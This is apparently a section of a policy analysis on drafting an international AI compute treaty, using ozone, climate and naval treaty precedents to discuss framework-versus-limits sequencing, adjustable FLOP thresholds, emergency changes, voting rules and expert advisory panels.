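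Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute between activities. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to have outside evaluators verify them. The first measure bears directly on what Kaplan most wants to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight. Lorica would give that measure and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as model performance. Neither has a standard unit yet, and companies could easily disagree about what share of a research project an AI system did.

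None of these reports would limit the computation that finished models use to reason for longer or to run as thousands of agents at once. Only a count of chips limits that computation.

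## Signing a framework first or binding limits first

Once negotiators have a unit to count in, they have to decide whether the first treaty should contain limits. The ozone negotiators left limits to a second treaty, which came 30 months after the first. This order lets states commit to a goal before they agree on numbers. For AI, the worry is that the technology may change too much between the two treaties.

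### What the Vienna Convention required

The articles of the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) contain no numerical limits and don't require anyone to stop producing any substance. An annex lists CFCs, but only as substances for scientists to study. Parties must take "appropriate measures", within their means and capabilities, against activities likely to damage the ozone layer. They must also adopt policies to control such activities "should it be found" that these do harm. In 1985 governments still disagreed about whether anyone had found such harm, so a sceptical government could sign without conceding that it existed.

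The duties to share information are more specific. Parties cooperate in research on the chemistry of the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet radiation, possible substitutes and the economics of the problem. They monitor the ozone layer and send the results to world data centres. They exchange technical, commercial and legal information, and whoever receives confidential information must combine it into totals before passing it on to all the parties. An AI framework could copy that rule almost unchanged. Governments would tell a secretariat how many chips each data centre holds, and the secretariat would circulate only the totals.

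The remaining articles are mostly about procedure. A Conference of the Parties reviews the science and can adopt protocols. The secretariat must send out the text of a proposed protocol at least six months before the meeting.

In practice, work on the framework and the binding limits overlapped. Under a resolution in the UN Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985), the programme ran the secretariat until the parties could choose a permanent one. The Vienna conference also asked the programme to work towards a protocol on CFCs and to hold a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, and its first limit, a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, began that July.

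Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol without using the Vienna Convention's formal procedure for adopting protocols. The request to UNEP, which specified a subject and a target year, was probably more useful.

### The same order for the climate

Climate negotiators also began with a framework. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but the protocol only entered into force in February 2005.

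Kyoto required developed countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels in the years 2008–2012, and set no limits for developing countries. The US Senate had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against signing any such agreement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Without the United States, the protocol could not meet its threshold for entry into force until Russia ratified it in November 2004. The countries that kept their targets met them as a group, helped greatly by the collapse of Soviet-era industry. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The parties then agreed a second round of targets for 2013–2020, which entered into force on the last day of 2020.

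The ozone and climate treaties both began with a framework, so the order of signing can't explain why their results differed. CFCs came from a few companies that could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. AI is closer to CFCs in the number of producers, but closer to fossil fuels in how much governments expect to gain from it.

Kyoto also shows that ratifying a framework is weak evidence that a country will accept binding limits later. The United States ratified the climate convention in October 1992, within five months of its adoption, and then rejected Kyoto's limits. If Washington and Beijing both ratified an AI framework quickly, it might be a success, or it might be a framework that required nothing of them.

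### What the calendar would look like for AI

Two other treaties are useful for comparison. In November 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against organised crime together with protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling. For the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers met for three months and signed limits on the tonnage and guns of their warships, without a framework. The table applies each treaty's intervals to a hypothetical AI agreement whose first text governments adopt in January 2027.

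| Precedent | First text to adoption of limits or protocol | Adoption to entry into force | Total | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | None | 18 months | 18 months | July 2028 |
| Organised crime (trafficking protocol) | None | 37 months | 37 months | February 2030 |
| Ozone | 30 months | 15 months | 45 months | October 2030 |
| Climate | 67 months | 86 months | 153 months | October 2039 |

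Adopting everything on the same day saved the organised-crime negotiators only eight months compared with the ozone treaties, because ratification took so long. The naval treaty was faster largely because it needed only five ratifications.

The ozone row also makes the process look shorter than it was, because it starts with the adoption of the convention, and governments had been negotiating since January 1982. If AI talks began in January 2027 and took as long as the ozone talks from start to finish, the protocol would enter into force in January 2034.

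On some forecasts, an ozone-style protocol arriving in October 2030 would come too late to prevent AI from automating AI research. Scher and colleagues reported in late 2025 that some independent experts' median dates for this automation ranged from 2028 to 2033.

Numbers can also go out of date while states ratify. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a threshold written in January 2027 would be too high by a factor of

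3^(45/12) ≈ 62

by October 2030. This particular problem is actually smaller if the framework comes first, because negotiators choose the number later. With ozone's 15 months between adoption and entry into force, the threshold would be off by a factor of only about four. With Kyoto's 86 months it would be off by about 2,600. A framework therefore gives negotiators fresher numbers, but leaves training unlimited while they work.

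### A framework convention on global AI challenges

The most developed proposal for an AI framework comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives the climate and organised-crime conventions as examples of framework conventions and doesn't mention the ozone treaties. The proposed convention would aim at beneficial, safe and inclusive AI "on behalf of all humanity", with separate objectives for sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making decisions about AI that the world can regard as legitimate.

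States that sign the convention would accept these objectives, some common principles and a process for negotiating protocols. States would then negotiate and sign each protocol separately, so that urgent ones needn't wait for contentious ones. The paper sketches nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, military use and the possible emergence of sentient AI. It proposes a Conference of the Parties at the start and suggests leaving other institutions to the protocols, so that states can agree on the convention sooner.

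The first protocol would deal with global safety and security, in particular the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. Parties would promise not to allow any system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, to enforce common standards and to cooperate with verification. The protocol would sort AI systems by risk:

- Systems with negligible global risk face no common restrictions.
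- Systems with manageable risk require licences that meet international standards.
- Systems with tolerable but higher risk may be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems with unacceptable risk are prohibited until adequate safety measures exist.

A political council would choose how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much each kind of system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Nuclear engineers can analyse how a reactor fails part by part, but nobody can do this for a frontier AI model, and the paper acknowledges that the methods for estimating AI risk are in their infancy. It proposes that regulators rely on the most conservative of the reasonable estimates while scientists disagree. That could easily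 put every new frontier model in the prohibited class, or start a dispute over which estimates are reasonable. A FLOP threshold is a much worse measure of risk, but inspectors can apply it on the first day.

The case for speed is that systems that pose global risks could arrive within a few years, and states may have to act before they fully understand the problem. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that governments without a prepared agreement might respond to a sudden crisis with badly designed measures. They want the convention and first protocol adopted as soon as possible, with a core group of states joining the protocol first. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, likewise argue that international legal efforts are urgent in light of technology executives' warnings.

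Nine subjects are a lot for a treaty that has to be agreed quickly. The Vienna Convention covered only the ozone layer. A government that cares mainly about sharing AI's benefits could reasonably hold up a safety protocol until it got something in return. Limiting the convention to safety would make this harder, but it would also give that government less reason to join.

### Why the Council of Europe's convention can't do this job

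One AI treaty is already called a framework convention. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

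Parties to the treaty must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency, oversight, protection against discrimination, and remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. They must also assess and manage risks, and consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on certain uses. Each state can apply these obligations to private companies or deal with the risks from those companies another way.

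The convention's exclusions leave little room for applying it to the development of frontier models, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought in 2024 that it could potentially apply. It doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run is this kind of research and development, so a compute cap would mostly regulate what the convention leaves out. The parties can consider adding to the convention, but a separate treaty would be simpler.

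### Limits first, conditions for lifting them later

Finke reverses the Vienna order, with the cap on training compute first and the conditions for raising it later.

He looked for precedents for an agreed exit in the ozone treaties and seven other arms control, climate and other agreements. None set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Mostly they contain rules for a state that wants to leave early. An AI agreement needs more because most supporters of a cap want to lift it eventually and collect the benefits of better AI.

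Finke judges possible conditions mainly by whether they track the real risk, then by how much freedom they leave governments, whether everyone can verify them, and whether they have worked before. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies can use the wait to prepare to race. A period without serious AI incidents is also measurable, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident, and safe behaviour by today's models is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness matters most, but nobody knows how to specify it yet.

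The parties would therefore create an organisation to propose conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. It would have five years to do this, and could also observe how the cap affects safety research in that time. The parties themselves would then have to accept the conditions, because some governments will worry more about AI than others, and Finke doesn't expect them to let experts decide for them. If the parties can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

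A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the parties would have time to respond. The notice period is fairly short; only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter one. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

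The full draft from Scher and colleagues also has limits from the start but makes leaving much harder.

| | Ozone treaties | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first treaty | Research, information, procedure | Cap on training compute | Training cap, chip monitoring, research restrictions |
| Left for later | Limits on chemicals | Conditions for raising the cap | How to build superintelligence safely |
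| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, plus a possible 2 | Unlimited, with a review every 3 years |
| Withdrawal | After 4 years, with 1 year's notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state would also have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and could still face sabotage or military action if it then tried to build superintelligence. They cite North Korea as a precedent. It faced UN sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and testing a nuclear weapon, but those sanctions didn't end its nuclear programme.

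The weakest point in Finke's design is probably the end of year five. An extension requires agreement, so a government that wants the cap gone can reject every proposed condition and wait. Companies that expect this outcome will prepare for it, which is Finke's own objection to fixed expiry dates. He suggests letting a subset of signatories decide, which prevents a single small state from blocking the next phase but doesn't help if the United States or China is the one refusing. The obvious fix is to keep the cap until the parties agree on something else, but then governments may not sign because they can't be sure that the cap will ever end.

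### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues want immediate limits, but in an appendix they also describe a slower, six-stage way to reach them. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and researching verification. The second stage adds secure communication channels, notice of large training runs, and confidential annual reports on the most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres. In the third, the two governments negotiate a ban on training above the threshold and test methods for checking how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world uses the time gained to work on safety and the social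 effects of superintelligence, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence.

The first two stages are much like the Vienna Convention, but their research has a different purpose. Ozone scientists had to establish that CFCs caused harm, and checking production was comparatively easy. In these stages, much of the early work goes into verification, because neither country would stop large training runs on the other's word. An AI framework that copied Vienna's list of research subjects would probably put too much effort into assessing danger and too little into learning how to inspect a data centre.

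The September 2026 agreement to set up a US–China channel for AI incidents belongs to the second stage. Advance notice of training runs would be a natural next step, since it requires neither government to accept a limit. The stages have no dates, however. Waiting made the ozone hole worse without making CFC factories harder to find, but Scher and colleagues warn elsewhere that delay on AI could make enforcement impossible if chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

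### What to put in the first treaty

If dangerous systems are at least ten years away, a drafter can follow the Vienna Convention fairly closely. The first treaty should require annual reports of chips and large training runs in a common unit, fund research on verification, and require negotiations on a compute protocol by a specific year. Limits can come later, but reporting should start right away because negotiators will need several years of figures to choose a baseline.

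If such systems could arrive within about four years, the limits have to be in the first treaty. The naval treaty is then a better guide than the ozone or climate treaties, because it involved a few powerful states, a short text and crude numbers. One option is to start with a freeze, as Montreal did, by capping training runs at the size of the largest one already completed. This cap would be far weaker than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues want, and models would keep improving through better methods, but it would cost companies very little on the first day. Signatories can avoid waiting for ratification by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally, as governments did with the main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

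Most governments don't know which of these situations they are in. They could sign a framework that contains a fallback limit, such as a freeze that starts after 18 months unless the parties have adopted a protocol by then. Delay would then bring the limit closer, whereas under the Vienna Convention it could benefit a government that opposed limits.

The best argument against putting any limit in the first text is political. A commenter on *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that nearly all treaties in which a party gives something up begin with high-level agreement on a common goal and leave the details to negotiation. The naval treaty is a partial exception, since the American secretary of state opened the conference by listing the ships each navy should scrap. But those governments had come to discuss naval limits, whereas in 2026 the United States rejects international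 control of AI outright. A cap that neither it nor China signs would limit almost nothing. A framework with mandatory reporting is probably the most both might accept soon, and even that is uncertain.

### How to recognise a stalled framework

Counting ratifications is a poor test of a framework, as the American ratification of the climate convention showed. A better test is whether the parties are producing what a protocol would need.

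Missing data is an early sign that a framework is stalling. The Paris climate agreement required new national emission plans by February 2025, and Finke notes that by September only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs. If the United States or China failed to report its chips for two years running, negotiators would have no baseline for a limit. Another bad sign is a series of meetings that produces no draft with numbers, even disputed ones. A framework can also stall after the protocol is finished if a country whose participation is essential signs but never asks its legislature to ratify, as happened with Kyoto.

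On a rough schedule based on the ozone treaties, governments that adopt a framework in January 2027 should begin formal negotiations on limits by about October 2028 and adopt a protocol by July 2029. AI moves faster than ozone depletion did, so they should aim for earlier dates.

The UN's current talks are not on this schedule. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* explains that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance follows up the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The dialogue first met nearly 22 months after the compact. At about the same point after Vienna, governments were already negotiating limits on CFCs. Nobody has asked the dialogue to produce a protocol, though, so it would be unfair to call it stalled.

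If a framework missed the October 2028 date, the states that control most of the chips could negotiate limits among themselves and invite the others to join later. They could still use the framework's reports and shared units if its parties had started collecting them in the first year.

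## Writing limits that can be changed without a new treaty

The first limits will go out of date, whichever treaty contains them. The ozone negotiators expected this and gave the parties two ways to change the rules. An adjustment changes existing limits and binds every party without new ratification. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical, and binds only the parties that ratify it. The original protocol only required parties to halve CFCs, and they moved to a complete phase-out through adjustments alone. AI negotiators would need an adjustment procedure even more, because a fixed compute limit gets weaker every year.

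### How an adjustment works

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol sets out the steps:

1. Expert panels report, and on the basis of their reports a party can propose a new limit or a new ODP for a chemical that the protocol already covers.
2. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
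4. If they have exhausted all efforts at consensus, they can vote. A proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 countries and a majority of the others.
5. The depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official text) notifies the parties. The change binds all of them six months later, even those that voted against it, unless the decision gives another date.

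In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The option to vote still matters, because a small group that refuses to compromise knows the others could go ahead without its agreement.

According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the parties adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, the depositary sent the notice about two months later, and most of the set entered into force on 5 August 1996. The six months' notice required before adoption brings the total from eight months to fourteen. The parties normally meet once a year, so new evidence may also have to wait for the next meeting, which makes 18 months a more realistic figure.

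An adjustment can be as small as one changed number. One 1995 adjustment, in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for HCFCs. This lowered one part of each developed country's cap by about a tenth, and no parliament had to vote on it.

### When the parties need an amendment

Adding a chemical takes much longer because it requires an amendment. The parties adopt an amendment by consensus or a two-thirds majority, but a minimum number of them, usually 20, must then ratify it before it enters into force. A report for the European Commission, *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2003), found that three of the first four amendments each took 26 months to enter into force. Even then, they bound only the countries that had ratified them. More than three years after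 its adoption, the Beijing Amendment applied to only 46 of 184 countries.

Almost all parties eventually ratify amendments to the ozone treaties. By July 2025, 197 parties had ratified every amendment except the newest, which covers HFCs and had 163 ratifications after nearly nine years, according to IISD's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025).

Manufacturers can use the delay to build a market, which then gives them and their customers a reason to resist controls. The parties had known since 1998 that the protocol didn't cover halon-1202, but they still hadn't added it when the European Commission report came out. Its estimated ODP is 1.25, which makes it more destructive to ozone than CFC-11. An AI company could similarly build a market for a technique that a treaty doesn't mention, and AI products spread much faster than halon fire extinguishers.

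### How the CFC schedule tightened

The table shows the limits on a developed country's consumption of the five original CFCs, as a share of its 1986 level, and the date each limit began under successive versions of the schedule.

| Share of 1986 level | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
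| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| 0% | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

Both revisions were adjustments. The London adjustment entered into force in March 1991. Its text, in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), committed the parties to meet again in 1992, aiming to speed up the phase-out. They met in Copenhagen and brought the end date forward by another four years. The Copenhagen adjustment entered into force in September 1993, just over three months before its first cut.

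At the London meeting the parties also adopted an amendment that added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Two years later they used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of those chemicals too, as UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* records. So each chemical has to go through the slower amendment procedure only once, when it is added.

Under the original 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the cut to 50% would also happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. This was useful because governments that disliked the cut would have had to win a vote to stop it.

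### What an AI treaty could leave to adjustment

An AI version of Article 2(9) might read:

> Based on the technical body's reports, the parties may adjust (a) the FLOP thresholds for training, post-training and reporting; (b) the largest chip cluster that may operate without monitoring; and (c) the factors for converting computation and chips into common units. An adjustment may not limit an activity that this agreement does not already cover.

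The first two items correspond to the percentages and dates in the CFC schedule, and the third to the ODPs. When the parties added HFCs in 2016, they also made the global warming potentials adjustable (UK government, *Kigali Amendment*, 2024). Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to use this power often, because new chips come out every year and developers keep changing the number formats they train in.

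Under the last sentence of the clause, a limit on inference or on some future kind of AI that runs on ordinary processors would need an amendment. But the line between changes that need an amendment and those that don't is harder to draw for AI than for chemicals, which the protocol lists by name. Suppose the parties want to deal with distillation by counting the computation that the stronger model uses to write training data toward the new model's total. Supporters would call this a correction to the unit, but opponents would object, with some justification, that it regulates inference for the first time.

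Negotiators could avoid some of these arguments by listing inference in the first treaty without limiting it. The parties to the ozone treaties did this with HCFCs. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) lists them as "transitional substances" that countries only had to report, and the parties needed a second amendment in 1992 to limit them. An AI treaty could avoid the need for a second amendment by letting the parties set the limit later through an adjustment. Some governments would refuse to sign such a treaty because they would be agreeing in advance to a limit of unknown size on something their whole economy uses.

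### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP admits models that would have needed

10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP

when the treaty began. An older estimate is that the requirement halves every eight months. After three years the cap would then admit what used to take 10²⁴ × 2^(36/8) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even an 18-month decision would let the cap loosen by a factor of 2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8 before the new number applied.

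Newer estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates about 2.5 times, but gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. The highest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

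| Estimate | Yearly fall | Halving time | Cap looser after 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9 months | 4× | 16× |
| Older estimate | 2.8× | 8 months | 4.8× | 23× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 32× | 1,000× |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 460× | 220,000× |

Epoch's figure is probably the best one for a training cap, because it is recent and measures the right kind of compute. It implies that two years after a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was set, developers could stay under it and still train models as capable as those that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The world's largest training runs had only just passed 10²⁶ FLOP when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out. On this estimate, a treaty that used the ozone procedure and tightened its cap every two or three years would hardly restrain developers.

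### A threshold that falls by itself

The obvious remedy is to write the tightening into the treaty, as the 1987 negotiators did with their last CFC cut. If the schedule divides the threshold by *s* every year, the cap after *t* years is

10²⁴ ÷ *s*ᵗ FLOP.

When *s* equals the true rate *r*, the cap keeps admitting the same level of capability. Here are two such schedules.

| Schedule | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
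|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (*s* = 2.5) | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²² |
| Fast (*s* = 10) | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ |

If the two rates differ, the error grows as (*r*/*s*)ᵗ. If the parties choose the fast schedule but compute requirements really fall by a factor of 2.5 a year, then after three years the cap is 64 times stricter than they intended and bans models that nobody considered dangerous when they signed. If they choose the slow schedule and requirements really fall by a factor of 10 a year, the cap is 64 times too loose after three years. A fixed cap would be 1,000 times too loose, so even a schedule that is much too slow removes most of the error.

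A schedule based on past rates might well be too fast, because the cap itself could slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. If a treaty stops runs from growing, researchers may find fewer gains of this kind. Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, and thinks better training data also explains a lot of the gains. Nobody has measured efficiency gains under a cap, since there has never been one.

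The fast schedule would also be hard to enforce. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, can do 10²² FLOP in about a week at 8-bit precision and 10²¹ in less than a day. By the third year, a developer could break the limit within a day without owning any monitored hardware. To prevent this, the parties would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate as the limit, from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6 and then to 0.16. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit, and they expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

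In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers what would happen if the trend continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Governments could then probably no longer control AI through compute at all, and lowering the threshold would only postpone this problem. Barnett therefore expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

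A reasonable compromise is a threshold that falls by a factor of three a year and stops at 10²² FLOP, with a yearly adjustment to correct the rate. The threshold would reach that floor after a little over four years. Quarterly cuts of about 24% would be better than one annual cut, because companies would have less reason to rush a training run before the deadline. The treaty should specify that the threshold on the day a run starts applies until the run ends.

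To make the yearly correction, the parties would need evidence about the true rate. Scher and colleagues propose testing models from the medium-sized training runs that inspectors would monitor. If those models keep improving at the same number of FLOP, the threshold is falling too slowly.

### Emergency changes

The ozone treaties have no emergency procedure, and CFCs created little need for one. An AI agreement might need one, because a newly published training method could cut the compute requirement tenfold in a day.

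Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the head of the technical body, the Director-General, proposes ordinary changes to definitions and procedures. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research. These immediate changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

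A thirty-day emergency change is long enough to stop a training run, but it is not much use for limiting cluster size, because people have to find the newly covered chips and move them. The same draft gives countries 120 days to do this when the agreement begins, so an emergency change could expire before anyone had finished complying. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31. If that is allowed, the veto has little effect, but if it isn't, a government that wants to use a new method can wait a month for the change to expire.

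The power over forbidden research goes well beyond Article 2(9). It would let an official make an activity illegal immediately, whereas the ozone parties need an amendment to control a new chemical. The two governments can remove a Director-General who abuses this power, but only if both agree, and researchers in the other countries would not have this protection.

The draft has a second safeguard against an outdated threshold. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so either government can refuse a run that has become dangerous even if the other won't lower the cap. Neither can stop runs below 10²² FLOP, so keeping the reporting threshold up to date is more urgent than updating the cap.

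### Vetoes, double majorities and opt-outs

Two governments that each hold a veto can change a limit quickly, but only if they agree. This is why Scher and colleagues keep the council small. The veto also makes it much easier for the United States and China to join, since neither can be outvoted. Other countries have no vote on the limits that bind them, though the council can invite some of them to its debates. Countries with serious AI industries, such as France or South Korea, would probably want seats, and each additional veto would make agreement less likely.

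A veto normally preserves the existing rule, but a fixed compute cap loosens in effect even when the rule stays the same. A government that wants a looser cap can therefore get one by vetoing every proposal to lower it. Under an automatic schedule, the cap keeps falling unless both governments agree to stop it, so either government can use its veto to keep the schedule in place. A government that doubted the schedule would be less willing to sign, but negotiators could offer it a review after three years.

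The 1987 rule for adjustments required the countries voting in favour to represent at least half of total consumption. In 1990 the ozone parties replaced this condition with the double majority, which gave developing countries more voting power when the treaty needed them to join. If an AI treaty weighted votes by compute, as the 1987 rule weighted them by consumption, the United States could block any change alone, because by most estimates it has more than half of the world's AI computing power.

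About 150 of the 198 parties are now Article 5 (developing) countries. If every party votes, a two-thirds majority requires 132 votes. Even if all 48 or so developed countries are in favour, 84 Article 5 countries must also agree, which is more than half of them. Requiring a separate majority of developing countries therefore adds nothing when every party votes, and the rule mainly protects developed countries from being outvoted.

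An AI treaty could let its limits be changed by a double majority, meaning a majority of countries with large data centres and a majority of those without. No single government could then stop a change, so decisions would be more reliable than under a veto, though slower than a deal between two governments. But the United States and China could both be outvoted, and at present neither seems likely to accept that for a limit on its most important technology.

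A third possibility is an opt-out procedure, in which a change enters into force on a fixed date for every country that hasn't objected in time. The European Commission report found this procedure in eight other environmental agreements and recommended that the ozone parties consider a faster procedure for new chemicals. The protocol already used an opt-out for its lists of products containing CFCs. Parties that didn't object to a list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties.

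Opt-outs are fast and make joining easy, since a country never has to accept a change it dislikes. But the countries that matter most may be the ones to object. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. If China opted out of a lower training threshold, American companies would demand the same, and the change would achieve nothing. Opt-outs would work better for less important matters, such as the conversion factor for a new chip.

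### Raising a limit again

The ozone parties have almost always tightened their limits, and the exceptions have been small. The London adjustment dropped the 20% cut planned for 1993 but made the later cuts deeper. In 2018, the parties let developed countries use a small remaining allowance of HCFCs for a few more purposes, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment. Most supporters of an AI cap, however, hope to raise it eventually, whereas nobody expected CFCs to become safe.

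The treaty should have different voting rules for lowering and raising a limit. If the parties lower a limit too far, companies lose money and the public waits longer for useful models, but the parties can raise it again at the next meeting. If they raise it too far, somebody may train a dangerous model, and Barnett argues that governments could not reliably verify afterwards that every copy was gone. Drafters could let a double majority lower a limit, but allow an increase only if the main AI powers agree by consensus and any safety conditions in the treaty are met.

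The objection to this asymmetry is that only cautious governments may accept it. A country that expects large benefits from AI may regard a limit that is easy to lower and hard to raise as permanent. The parties could reassure it by promising to vote every two years on raising the threshold, and to publish an explanation if they refuse. At Epoch's estimated rate, a one-year pause in the automatic schedule loosens the cap tenfold, so a pause that long should have to meet the same conditions as a deliberate tenfold increase.

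### Binding states without fresh consent

Treaty law is based on consent, but an adjustment can bind a country that voted against it. A legislature may ratify one limit and later find that the country must comply with another. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but senators get no vote on an adjustment.

Each part of the usual defense of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is weaker for AI. That defense is that countries consented to the procedure when they joined, knew that an adjustment can't add a chemical, and can leave with a year's notice. But a lower FLOP threshold could shut down an AI company's main business, whereas a chemical firm usually had other products. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, two governments could decide for everyone, and a country that left would have to give up its large chip clusters.

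A US federal appeals court raised a related objection in 2006, when it refused to enforce decisions by the ozone parties on exemptions for methyl bromide. It held that the decisions were not law within the United States, and warned that treating them as law would raise constitutional problems by handing legislative power to an international body. Congress had already provided for adjustments, which are separate from such decisions. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol as including adjustments that the parties adopt, and directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule when the protocol's schedule gets faster.

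An AI treaty would need a similar law in each major country, requiring a regulator to apply whatever threshold is currently in force. For emergency changes, the US Congress would also have to authorise temporary orders in advance. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments for weeks or months, by which time a 30-day measure would have expired.

Negotiators could also put a range in the treaty, such as 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP for the training threshold. The parties could adjust the threshold within this range without new ratification, but would need an amendment to go outside it. Legislators would then know the strictest and loosest limits they were agreeing to. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps pace would reach the bottom of the range in two years, so the parties would need to start negotiating an amendment almost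 as soon as the treaty entered into force.

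## Setting up expert panels that advise the parties

When the ozone parties consider tightening a limit, experts tell them how much damage the chemicals are doing and how quickly industry could manage without them. Several bodies now advise governments on the dangers of AI, but none is responsible for working out which limits on AI are feasible and what they would cost. A treaty that lowered a compute threshold every year would need that advice constantly.

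### The three ozone panels

Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties review the limits every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. There are now three panels, and all were due to report again in 2026.

- The Scientific Assessment Panel reports how much of each chemical is in the atmosphere and when the ozone layer is likely to recover.
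- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel reports what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports which substitutes exist, when they will be ready and what they cost.

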